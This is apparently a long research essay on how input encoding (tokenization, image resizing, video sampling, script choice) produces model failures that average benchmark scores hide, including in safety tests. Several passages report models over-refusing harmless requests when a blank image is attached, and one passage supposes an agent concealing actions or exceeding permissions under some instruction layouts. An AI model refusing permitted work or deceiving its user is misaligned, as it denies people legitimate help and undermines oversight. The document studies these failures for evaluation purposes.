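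Models that receive frames at the same rate can also make opposite mistakes. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) asked models to record events in videos and gave the Qwen models two frames per second. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL reported far too many events, while the two larger versions reported too few. Sparse frames can make a model miss events, but they do not explain why it would report many that never happened.

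Some information exists only in the changes between frames. *Time Blindness* (2025) used videos whose content is visible only through movement. People identified more than 95% of them at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59% at 10 and none at 1. The models scored 0% at every rate from 1 to 30, and training on 1,100 such videos did not help. Sampling at one frame per second removed the information people needed, but the frames at 30 still contained it, so the models' failure at that rate must have come from how they processed the sequence.

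## Why average scores do not show these failures

Most of the failures described so far were found by users who ran into them by chance or by researchers who built special tests, not through a drop in a benchmark score. The simplest reason is that a rare failure barely changes an average. But averages can also miss failures that are common in real use, because of what benchmarks contain and how their questions are written.

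### How far a small slice lowers an average

Suppose that a slice makes up a share p of a test. If a model's accuracy is b inside the slice and a on all the other questions, its overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · a + p · b = a − p · (a − b).

A slice where the model does worse lowers the average by the slice's share of the test times the accuracy gap between the slice and the rest. If the model scores 20% on a slice that makes up 1% of the test and 90% on the rest, the average is 89.3%, only 0.7 points below 90%.

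A drop that small is hard to tell from chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies from one random set of questions to another, is also about 0.7 points. The test would need nearly 8,000 questions for the drop to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. But scoring the slice separately shows the failure clearly, even with 2,000 questions. About 20 of them belong to the slice, and the model answers about 4 of those correctly, compared with 18 at its usual accuracy.

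A rarer slice may not appear in the test. If it makes up 0.1% of questions, a random test of 1,000 questions has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of it. The test is about equally likely to contain exactly one such question, and one wrong answer is not enough to show a pattern. A product that handles a million requests a day would receive about a thousand from the same slice.

### Slices that nobody has labelled

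A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different kinds of case. If nobody has recorded which case is which, a model can do badly on one kind while its overall score looks excellent. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave this general problem its name, hidden stratification.

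Their best-known example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model had apparently learned in part to recognise patients who had already been treated. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test, so the overall AUC mostly reflected these easier cases.

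The dilution formula also applies to a hip fracture model that found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in a test, but only 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13% of the cases. These figures imply that it found about 99.1% of the others. The neck fractures lowered the overall score by only one percentage point, although they accounted for more than half of the missed fractures.

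An average can hide an encoding failure in the same way, although neither of these models failed because of its input encoding. Encoding failures may be even harder to find, because datasets seldom record the properties that matter. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that sorting X-rays by recorded attributes misses failures that come from properties of the image signal, which clinical records leave out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have. A typical benchmark labels each question with its subject, but does not record how tall the letters in a scan are after resizing, or whether the answer to an addition problem has one more digit than the numbers being added. A short program could calculate either property, but someone first has to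 suspect that it matters.

### Benchmarks that rarely test the hidden information

Standard benchmarks contain few questions that depend on what an encoding hides. For example, only 1.9% of the questions in four such benchmarks contained a glitch token, and the token seldom affected the answer.

This may also be why Chiu found no measure of tokenizer quality that reliably predicted English benchmark scores. Chiu applied six measures to 24 tokenizers from models released between 2019 and 2025. For 22 of them, a public leaderboard listed the model's scores on six English benchmarks, which mainly test reasoning and knowledge. The strongest correlation was −0.38, between tokens per word and scores on the academic test MMLU-Pro. It shrank to −0.26 after Chiu accounted for model size.

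None of the 77 correlations was statistically significant after Chiu corrected for the number of comparisons. But with only 22 models, a correlation had to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Average scores also varied widely for reasons other than the tokenizer. Five Qwen2.5 models with the same tokenizer had average scores from 6.6 to 32.0, nearly the full range of the leaderboard.

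Chiu attributes the result to a mismatch between measures and benchmarks and does not conclude that tokenization is irrelevant in English. Tokenizers differ little in how they split English, and seven of the models kept between 64% and 73% of English words whole. In Chiu's multilingual comparison, where tokenizers differ much more, the same measure did predict scores.

The study is weak evidence about encoding failures because its six metrics measure how efficiently a tokenizer compresses text. Two tokenizers can be equally efficient on English prose while one groups digits from the left and the other from the right. A benchmark would show the difference only if it included long sums.

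### Visual questions that models answer without the picture

Some questions appear to depend on information that the encoding may lose, but a model can answer them without it. This is true of many questions about pictures. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images or videos, and did not tell them that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

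The researchers then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Remaining questions, with images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
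| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |

These figures make the benchmarks look worse than they are, because they include lucky guesses. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for guessing with the ratio

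(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c),

where c is the accuracy expected from chance. For one small model, the uncorrected ratio was 0.83 on a benchmark called BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. After the correction, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so BLINK depended on its pictures far more than the first figure suggested. The same correction lowers GPT-5.1's ratio on MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, from 63% to 45%.

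Luck also affects the filtering. If three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, so this method would discard more than half of even a perfect visual benchmark. The filter probably also kept many questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on what was left of MicroVQA, but guessing would score at least 20%, since the questions have at most five options. The scores in the last column therefore understate how well the models read pictures.

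Even so, chance cannot explain results well above the guessing rate, and a further experiment shows how much the wording of the questions can reveal about the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, still without images, it beat the leading vision models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on the benchmark's own questions did give it an advantage that the others lacked.

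*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used a filter that is less sensitive to luck. Five smaller models from different developers answered 23,250 questions from 18 visual benchmarks eight times each, without the pictures. The researchers then removed every question with average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions, which eliminated 40.7% of the questions. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, the models averaged 66.7% without seeing the diagrams.

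*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of academic and professional subjects, lists some ways to answer such questions, based on examples from its own test. The text may already state the decisive facts, general knowledge may rule out the other options, or the form of the options may reveal the answer.

If a model can answer a question from the text alone, its answer stays correct however badly the system shrinks the picture. Suppose resizing ruins the pictures for 1% of a benchmark's questions. If the model can answer about 40% of those from the text, the 0.7-point drop in the earlier example becomes roughly 0.4 points.

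Other visual tests do depend on their pictures. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the open model LLaVA answered 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions correctly with the pictures and 50% without them, which is no better than guessing. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), withholding the images from six open models lowered their accuracy on the basic questions by 34 to 61 percentage points. Benchmark designers can evidently avoid the problem, but many popular benchmarks still have it.

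### Tests written in one clean format

Most benchmark questions are well spelled, written in the usual script and laid out consistently. A failure that occurs only in a format missing from the test does not affect the score, however often users write that way.

The TokSuite models trained by Altıntaş and colleagues answered most questions correctly in their standard form, but their accuracy fell by about half when the questions used decorative letters. A test with only the standard form would not have revealed this drop.

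Even when a test includes altered questions, reporting only their average score hides which alterations a model handles badly. The models with the XGLM and BLOOM tokenizers both lost 22% of their accuracy on average. On decorative letters, the XGLM model lost 11% and the BLOOM model lost 57%. On changes to accents in other languages, the XGLM model lost 49% and the BLOOM model lost 34%. A developer whose users often leave out accents should therefore prefer BLOOM, but the averages do not show this.

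Ordinary writing habits can produce the same gap. People often type Indian languages in Latin letters. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, describes a study in which models consistently did worse on messages typed this way than on messages in the native scripts, even when the models seemed to understand what the user wanted. A benchmark that uses only native scripts does not measure this difference.

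### Which questions fail when the tokens change

An average drop in score doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong. A ten-point drop on 1,000 questions could mean that the failure rate on every question rose by ten percentage points, or that the model now always fails 100 questions it used to always get right, while the other 900 are unaffected. In the second case, a user who asks one of those 100 questions can't get a correct answer by trying again.

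Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured failure rates for individual questions. They tested the open model OLMo-2 7B Instruct on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval and on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and a version of GSM8K that asks for a short Python program instead of a number. For each question, they compared two ways of producing 151 answers:

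- In one, the model received the usual tokens every time, and random variation in its output produced different answers.
- In the other, the researchers switched off that variation and split the question into tokens differently each time, with the usual split as one of the 151.

The text of the question was identical throughout. If P is the share of wrong answers, the change for each question is

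ΔP = P(wrong with the usual tokens) − P(wrong with varied tokens),

so a negative value means that the unusual splits made the model fail more often.

The effect differed greatly between questions and between benchmarks. The rise in failure rates was clearest on the two programming tests, where it affected many problems. On GSM8K, failure rates became more spread out. On most MMLU questions, the model was still either almost always right or almost always wrong.

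The answer format may explain some of this. On MMLU, the model only has to choose one of four letters, so a small disturbance may leave its choice unchanged. But a program has to pass every check, so one faulty line can make it fail. An average weighted mostly toward multiple-choice questions could therefore understate how sensitive a model is to its encoding when it writes code.

Some questions had a positive ΔP, and these gains offset part of the losses on other questions in the average. Part of the gains may come from how the comparison was made. Only the answers with the usual tokens were subject to random variation in the output, which can make the model get a question wrong that it would otherwise get right.

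The exact split can determine whether the model succeeds. For each of five HumanEval problems, between 1 and 13 of 256 random splits led to a working program. Jain and colleagues then merged the pieces of each successful split step by step, keeping a merge only if the model still produced a working program. This yielded 374, 51 and 34 further successful splits for three of the problems and none for the other two.

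### Gains that conceal losses

A new version of a model can have a higher average score even though an existing weakness has gotten worse. Suppose its accuracy rises from 90% to 91% on the ordinary questions that make up 99% of a test, but falls from 20% to zero on the remaining 1%. Its overall score still rises from 89.3% to 90.1%. A developer who compares only the two averages will release the new version as an improvement.

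Ye and colleagues observed a loss of this kind during training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on geometry problems with diagrams. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, which in this case was given for correct answers in the right format. They also tested how well the model could find a named point in a plot and read its coordinate. The test used 600 pairs of plots. Each pair had the same question but different answers, and the model had to answer both correctly.

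| | Before training | After training, first run | After training, second run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometry benchmark | 17.5% | 43.6% | 45.3% |
| Finding and reading a named point | 45.5% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

Reporting only the mean of the two tests would have shown a gain of 10 to 12 points. In the first run, the benchmark score hardly changed over the last 300 of the 400 training steps, although answers to individual questions kept switching between right and wrong. Over the same steps, accuracy at finding points fell by 7 points.

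This is good evidence that a rising score can hide a loss, but it doesn't show that the image encoding caused the loss. Training could change the vision encoder in these two runs. In separate runs, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and replaced every training picture with plain grey, and those models also lost 45 to 51 of the pairs the original model had solved. They lost many of the same pairs as the first two runs, usually with the same wrong answers.

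A benchmark gain may have little to do with vision. Models trained on the grey pictures improved by 12.5 points on the geometry benchmark when tested with real diagrams. The same amount of training with real diagrams produced a gain of 23.8 points, so about half of the improvement did not require any visual information during training.

Larger models and more training text can have a similar effect. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that both help mainly with common facts and patterns, and less reliably with rare ones. If a benchmark consists mostly of common material, its average score will rise faster than accuracy on the rare material.

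### When the average is the right measure

One reply to all this is that an average is supposed to ignore rare failures. Divide a product's requests into slices, and let qₖ be the share of requests in slice k, eₖ the model's error rate there and cₖ the cost of an error. The expected cost of errors per request is

Σₖ qₖ · cₖ · eₖ.

If every error does the same harm and the test has the same mix of slices as the product, the expected harm is proportional to the average error rate. The model with the higher average score is then the better choice, even if it fails completely on a small slice, and a developer who spends months repairing that slice may be wasting effort.

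A model's poor performance on one subgroup can be unimportant. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that sorts X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They considered this unlikely to matter to patients because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

Averages also rank models of very different strength fairly reliably. Yuan and colleagues removed questions that nearly every model answered correctly and questions with faulty or ambiguous answers, which left 31% of the original set. The order of 27 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Close competitors are harder to rank, and the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed on two of the three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues filtered. But even a correct ranking does not show where the best model fails.

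The reply does not hold when the test and the product contain different mixes of requests. If small print makes up 1% of a benchmark but 20% of the documents at a company that processes scanned forms, the model that scored 89.3% on the benchmark will be right only 76% of the time at the company. For someone who writes only in N'Ko, every request falls in the slice with the most heavily split text. Most patients in the pneumothorax test already had a drain, but a hospital would mainly want the model to find untreated collapsed lungs.

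Average scores can also mislead when some errors do more harm than others. A missed pneumothorax counts as one error whether or not the patient already has a chest drain to treat it, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

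## Where encoding failures affect safety

An encoding failure can cause harm when a model misreads a drug dose or fails to redact part of a card number. A model may also refuse a request in one form and answer it in another, even though it reads both correctly. Researchers have studied misreading far more than changes in refusal.

### Masking private numbers

Organisations often mask phone and card numbers before storing or sharing text. In one SUBTOKENTEST task, Hou and colleagues asked models to mask certain digits of phone, credit card and 18-digit identity numbers in realistic messages. The phone number 89218772549, for example, should become 892\*\*\*\*2549. GPT-4's tokenizer, which groups digits in threes from the left, would split this number into 892, 187, 725 and 49, so the mask has to end inside a token, after the first digit of 725.

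| Model | Whole answer correct | Numbers redacted (F1, from 0 to 1) | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 0.93 | 241 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 1.00 | 3,216 |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 0.92 | 239 |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 1.00 | 2,579 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 86% | 0.98 | 895 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 88% | 0.98 | 3,563 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8% | 0.76 | 289 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.12 | 514 |

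DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 usually found the right numbers and masked them, but they often made mistakes, which could be either leaving a private digit visible or hiding a harmless one. The study does not count these two errors separately, so DeepSeek-V3's 46% failure rate does not show how often it exposed private digits.

Digit grouping is a plausible cause of GPT-4's errors, but it cannot explain why the Qwen2.5 models did far worse, because they receive every digit as its own token. A company that needs reliable masking can use the model only to find the numbers and then mask them with an ordinary program, which can replace digits exactly.

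### Misread doses and medical images

A misread number is most dangerous when it still looks plausible. Suppose a scanned label reads "2.5 mg" and its decimal point is two pixels wide. If the system shrinks the scan to a quarter of its width, the point covers half a pixel and may fade into the background while the digits stay legible. The model would then read 25 mg, ten times the labeled dose.

It is unclear how often such errors would reach patients. Reddy and colleagues tested sums, and Vohra and Xu tested random codes and questions about photographs, so their error rates do not apply to prescriptions. A pharmacist or a dosing program might also detect a tenfold error.

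The evidence on medical images has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't test encoding. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. To test a method for finding weaknesses in classifiers, they deliberately made side views only 2% of the training images that showed the condition, and kept only classifiers with an accuracy gap of at least ten points. The experiment shows how a classifier can come to miss a condition in one kind of picture, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in hospitals. The front and side views went through the same conversion, whereas testing the same X-rays at two sizes would isolate the effect of resizing.

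Research on programs that flag toxic comments has the same limitation. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* that such a program may do poorly on comments about a particular demographic group. They measured how many labelled examples it takes to learn to recognise a group of comments, but did not vary the encoding or measure how often the program failed on each group.

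### Health messages typed in Latin letters

The best evidence of encoding failures in a medical setting comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which studied WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and other carers had sent to a maternal health charity in India. Models had to sort 3,153 messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. More than 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters, although both languages have their own scripts.

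The table gives the average results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek-V3 on the messages in Indian languages and Nepali.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Too little information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
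| Non-emergency | Too little information | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The models made more errors on messages in Latin letters, but they recognised about the same share of emergencies in both scripts. They made the most dangerous error, dismissing an emergency as harmless, less often when the message was in Latin letters. In most of the extra errors, the model classified the message as having too little information. A service that responded by asking another question would lose time, which matters in an emergency, but it would not send the patient away.

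These were different messages from different people, so the script may not account for the whole gap. To keep the medical content the same, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions into each language in both scripts. The score (weighted F1, from 0 to 100) was on average 5.4 points lower in Latin letters. Rewriting the charity's romanized messages in their native scripts also raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. The rewriting also cleaned up some spelling, but together the two experiments are good evidence that the written form itself caused errors.

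Some of the gap remained even when a model's written reasoning showed adequate understanding of both versions of a question. On these pairs, the score was 74.8 in native scripts and 70.9 in Latin letters.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at this charity. They multiply the 41 million people it has reached by the 56% of messages in Latin letters and by an average loss of 8.6%. The estimate assumes that each person sends one message and that a model sorts every message, but the study used past messages and did not test a working service. Many of the errors would be unnecessary requests for more information, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would be harmed.

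How a text is presented affects people's decisions too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians with models on altered medical texts. Replacing the text with a summary changed the clinicians' treatment decisions but not the models'. A lead author of related research told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, but people then use the models for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

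### The same safeguards in several languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and test whether they do. Repeating these tests in another language changes the tokens, but also how much relevant text the model was trained on and how natural the request sounds. A difference in refusal rates between languages is therefore only partial evidence about encoding.

Government AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries ran the largest joint test of this kind. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. People judged an answer acceptable if it was relevant and avoided enabling harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (the report does not say which is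 which). Most languages scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of it.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, its share of acceptable answers was about 8 points below that of the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The best of several languages will often beat English partly by chance, so these gaps probably overstate the difference. But they show that developers can't assume English results are an upper limit.

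The exercise also tested an AI model as a judge. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, they disagreed because the AI judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A developer who relies on such a judge could test a model in a language and still miss its failures there.

Translation can change whether a request is harmful. A question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tests respect for copyright in some countries, but the Canadian team that judged the Cantonese answers noted that the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The results also come from a single run with few judges per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

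*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a gap between languages in a smaller test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English. When the same prompts were translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe, with 5 to 8 in each language. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a model that answers 4% of prompts unsafely would give no unsafe answers to 75 prompts only about 5% of the time. However, a program translated the prompts and a small AI model judged the answers. In some languages, Vij and colleagues found errors in their own AI judge that were larger than the gap measured here.

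A survey by Badhe and colleagues describes two separate problems in languages with little training text. Models produce unsafe content more often, and they more often fail to follow instructions or stay on topic. Both problems appeared in the joint exercise. One model answered a Telugu question about someone's parents with an almost incomprehensible text about a film star. That answer is useless, but it doesn't show that the model was more likely to produce unsafe content.

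### Refusals that change when a picture is attached

A blank image adds tokens to a request without changing its meaning. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all.

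To separate a model's caution from its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, the researchers calculated a refusal threshold,

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F)),

where H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything. For Qwen3-VL-2B, H was 90.1% and F was 40.0% without the image, which gives c = −0.52. With the image, the shares rose to 96.8% and 74.1%, and c fell to −1.25. The paper reports this as a shift of +0.73 towards refusal.

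| Model | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, with image | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, with image | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | +0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3% | 77.6% | 96.9% | 98.5% | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.6% | 42.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.09 |
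| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 81.4% | 71.1% | 98.6% | 98.9% | −0.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8% | 27.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% | −0.54 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, reasoning on | 12.9% | 2.4% | 77.1% | 60.7% | −0.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, "Clean" version | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% | −0.85 |

The threshold clearly moved in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image, so the shift did not depend on the image being blank. The researchers could fairly compare the image with neutral text of the same token length in 15 settings. In 11 of them, the text did not reproduce the shift, so the longer input was not the cause there.

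Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, had reached the opposite conclusion, that refusal depends mainly on the text rather than the image. The two studies used different requests, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, and five of their ten models refused more than 90% of them in every condition. Their refusal rates for Qwen3-VL-8B, 97.0% without an image and 98.5% with a blank one, almost match those in the table. The large change in that model occurred on harmless requests that sounded risky, which Li and colleagues did not include. An image could therefore change whether the model refused a borderline request, even though the text determined its response in clear cases.

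Li and colleagues also found that the form of harmful content affected how often models refused. They paired a neutral question with an image that either showed a harmful activity or contained a written description of one. Refusal rates across models ranged from 10% to 93% for pictures and from 61% to 100% for written descriptions. A picture is usually more ambiguous than a sentence, so some of this difference may come from models not recognising what the picture showed.

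### How a serious failure could pass safety tests

These results fit into a longer argument that a model could pass its safety tests and still fail seriously in use:

1. A model's behaviour can depend on how an input is encoded, even when the content is the same.
2. Safety training and safety tests cover only a few encodings.
3. People use models with many more.
4. Average scores dilute failures that occur in only a few encodings.
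5. A serious failure can therefore go unnoticed in testing.

The blank-image and script experiments both kept the content fixed, so they support the claim that behaviour can depend on encoding. But the size of the effect varies widely. Attaching an image roughly doubled Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests but barely affected Qwen3-VL-32B's.

Public evidence on how well safety tests cover different languages is patchy. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) still describes safety research as disproportionately focused on English. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports refusal tests with thousands of requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. This is much better than testing only in English, but it includes no African or South Asian language. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes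 a model that classifies content according to a written policy. OpenAI compared the model's performance across languages using general-knowledge questions, and the larger version scored 83.5% in German and 80.2% in Bengali at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI notes that these tests do not directly assess how well the model classifies content.

Safety training may not need to cover every encoding if its effects carry over from one to another. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. The researchers used only text to find an internal signal associated with refusing harmful content, then strengthened it while models described images. The models refused more unsafe images but also some safe ones, so the signal did not carry over cleanly. Safety training can also degrade outside English, particularly in languages with little training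 text, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

Real use includes encodings that tests leave out. At the Indian charity, a test written only in native scripts would have missed the way most people wrote in Hindi and Telugu.

Average scores can hide safety losses as well as errors of ability. When Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert every message to clean native script and reason step by step, its overall score on romanized messages rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies it recognised fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have adopted a change that made the service miss more emergencies. In the blank-image study, the 22 shifts average almost exactly zero because the stricter and looser settings cancel out, but the average size of a shift,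 ignoring direction, is 0.42.

Dilution is less of a problem in tests of plainly harmful requests. A well-trained model should answer almost none of these, so a few failures stand out, and testers can read each one. This works only if the test includes the relevant encoding, the judge recognises harmful answers, and there are enough prompts. If a model fails on 1% of requests in some language, a test with 75 prompts in that language has about a 47% chance of finding no failures.

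Tests can also report failures that would not occur in use. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) checks for this by giving models the same clinical text and changing only whether they answer with a letter or in their own words. If a model chooses the wrong letter but gives sound advice in its own words, the test's format caused the failure.

Safety tests can therefore miss a serious encoding failure, but the argument doesn't show how often they do. The supporting studies mostly tested open models or older commercial ones, outside the products in which people use them. Those products may have other protections, such as a separate filter or a person who checks the output.

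### How much stronger models and reasoning help

There are fairly good reasons to expect these failures to fade. In the Qwen3-VL family, the blank image had a much smaller effect at 32 billion parameters than at 2, 4 or 8 billion. The newer Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B showed no clear shift in their thresholds. On the masking task, the leading reasoning models were nearly perfect.

A model's behavior can change in ways users would notice even when its threshold stays stable. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B refused 81.4% of the harmless requests without an image and 71.1% with one. Its refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, so here the image made the model more useful with no apparent loss of safety.

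Reasoning helps when a model can write out what the encoding hides, such as the digits of a phone number, but it did not reliably stabilise refusals. Turning reasoning on increased the blank image's effect from −0.05 to −0.64 in GLM-4.6V-Flash, but only from −0.85 to −0.95 in MiMo-VL-7B-RL. In InternVL3.5-8B, the effect reversed from −0.26 to +0.15. A blank image has no hidden detail for the model to recover, so it is not obvious what extra reasoning could correct.

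More processing did harm in the experiment with emergency messages, although that experiment combined reasoning with a change of script, so it is unclear which was responsible. GPT-4o did better when it reassessed only the messages it had first labelled as having too little information, recognising 69.3% of the emergencies in Latin letters, up from 64.3%.

### From ability to willingness

Most of this evidence concerns what models can do. A model that masks the wrong digit has made a mistake, and nothing suggests an intent to expose the number. Even the lower scores on health messages that the model had understood reflect poor judgement about urgency, not indifference to the patient. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* dropped 25 copyright prompts from its own test because the results depended on ability rather than safety.

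Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to measuring willingness. In most of their settings, the image came after the request. These models process text from left to right, so the image could not change how they processed the words of the request, but refusals still changed. In 11 of the 22 settings, the image had no clear effect on how well refusals separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

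The researchers also measured the average change that a blank image made to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's internal state at the last token before its answer. When they added this change to the model's state on 100 harmless text-only requests, refusals rose from 44 to 65. When they subtracted it on the same requests with an image present, refusals fell from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. In this model, at least, part of the image's effect is on the final decision to refuse.

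A model may refuse less often when a picture is attached simply because its training examples with pictures differed from those without. A shift in refusals is therefore not evidence of a harmful aim. The shift also went in both directions, as one would expect from an accident of training.

To show that a model's willingness to comply depends on encoding, a study would first have to show that the model understands the request equally well in both forms, for example by having it restate the request or complete a harmless task of the same difficulty. People fluent in the language would then need to judge answers from repeated runs. If the model still consistently refused in one form and complied in the other, lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the difference.

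Finding evidence about an AI agent's aims would require longer tasks. Researchers could give an agent the same job several times, with the same opportunities to deceive its user or exceed its permissions, changing only the language or layout of the instructions. They would also need to check that the agent could do equally difficult honest work in every version. If it repeatedly concealed its actions in one layout while showing that it understood the rules against doing so, that would be much stronger evidence of a hidden safety problem than any error in counting, masking or translation.

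## How to search for encoding failures systematically

Testers can start searching for encoding failures before anyone has seen a wrong answer. The programs that convert an input follow fixed rules, so testers can work out what each rule might lose or hide and write inputs that would reveal it. Later, searching through the model's errors may turn up failures that nobody thought of.

### Step 1: List every conversion

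| Conversion | What may go wrong | A test that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a file | A table loses its merged cells | Ask which columns a heading covers |
| Cleaning text | Decorative letters become plain ones | Ask for an exact copy |
| Splitting text into tokens | Letters and digits disappear inside tokens | Ask for the position of a letter |
| Adding a layout | An unusual separator confuses the model | Give the same list with several separators |
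| Resizing an image | Small print blurs | Make the print smaller step by step |
| Cutting an image into patches | Edges fall between patches | Move the picture by a few pixels |
| Sampling a video | Brief events fall between frames | Make an event shorter step by step |

For each conversion, testers need to know whether it destroys information, hides it or produces units that the model rarely saw in training. They can check for destruction without running the model by putting two inputs with different correct answers, such as scans that read "2.5 mg" and "25 mg", through the conversion and comparing the results. If the results are identical, no model can answer both correctly. If they differ but the model gives the same answer to both, the conversion preserved the difference and the model failed to use it.

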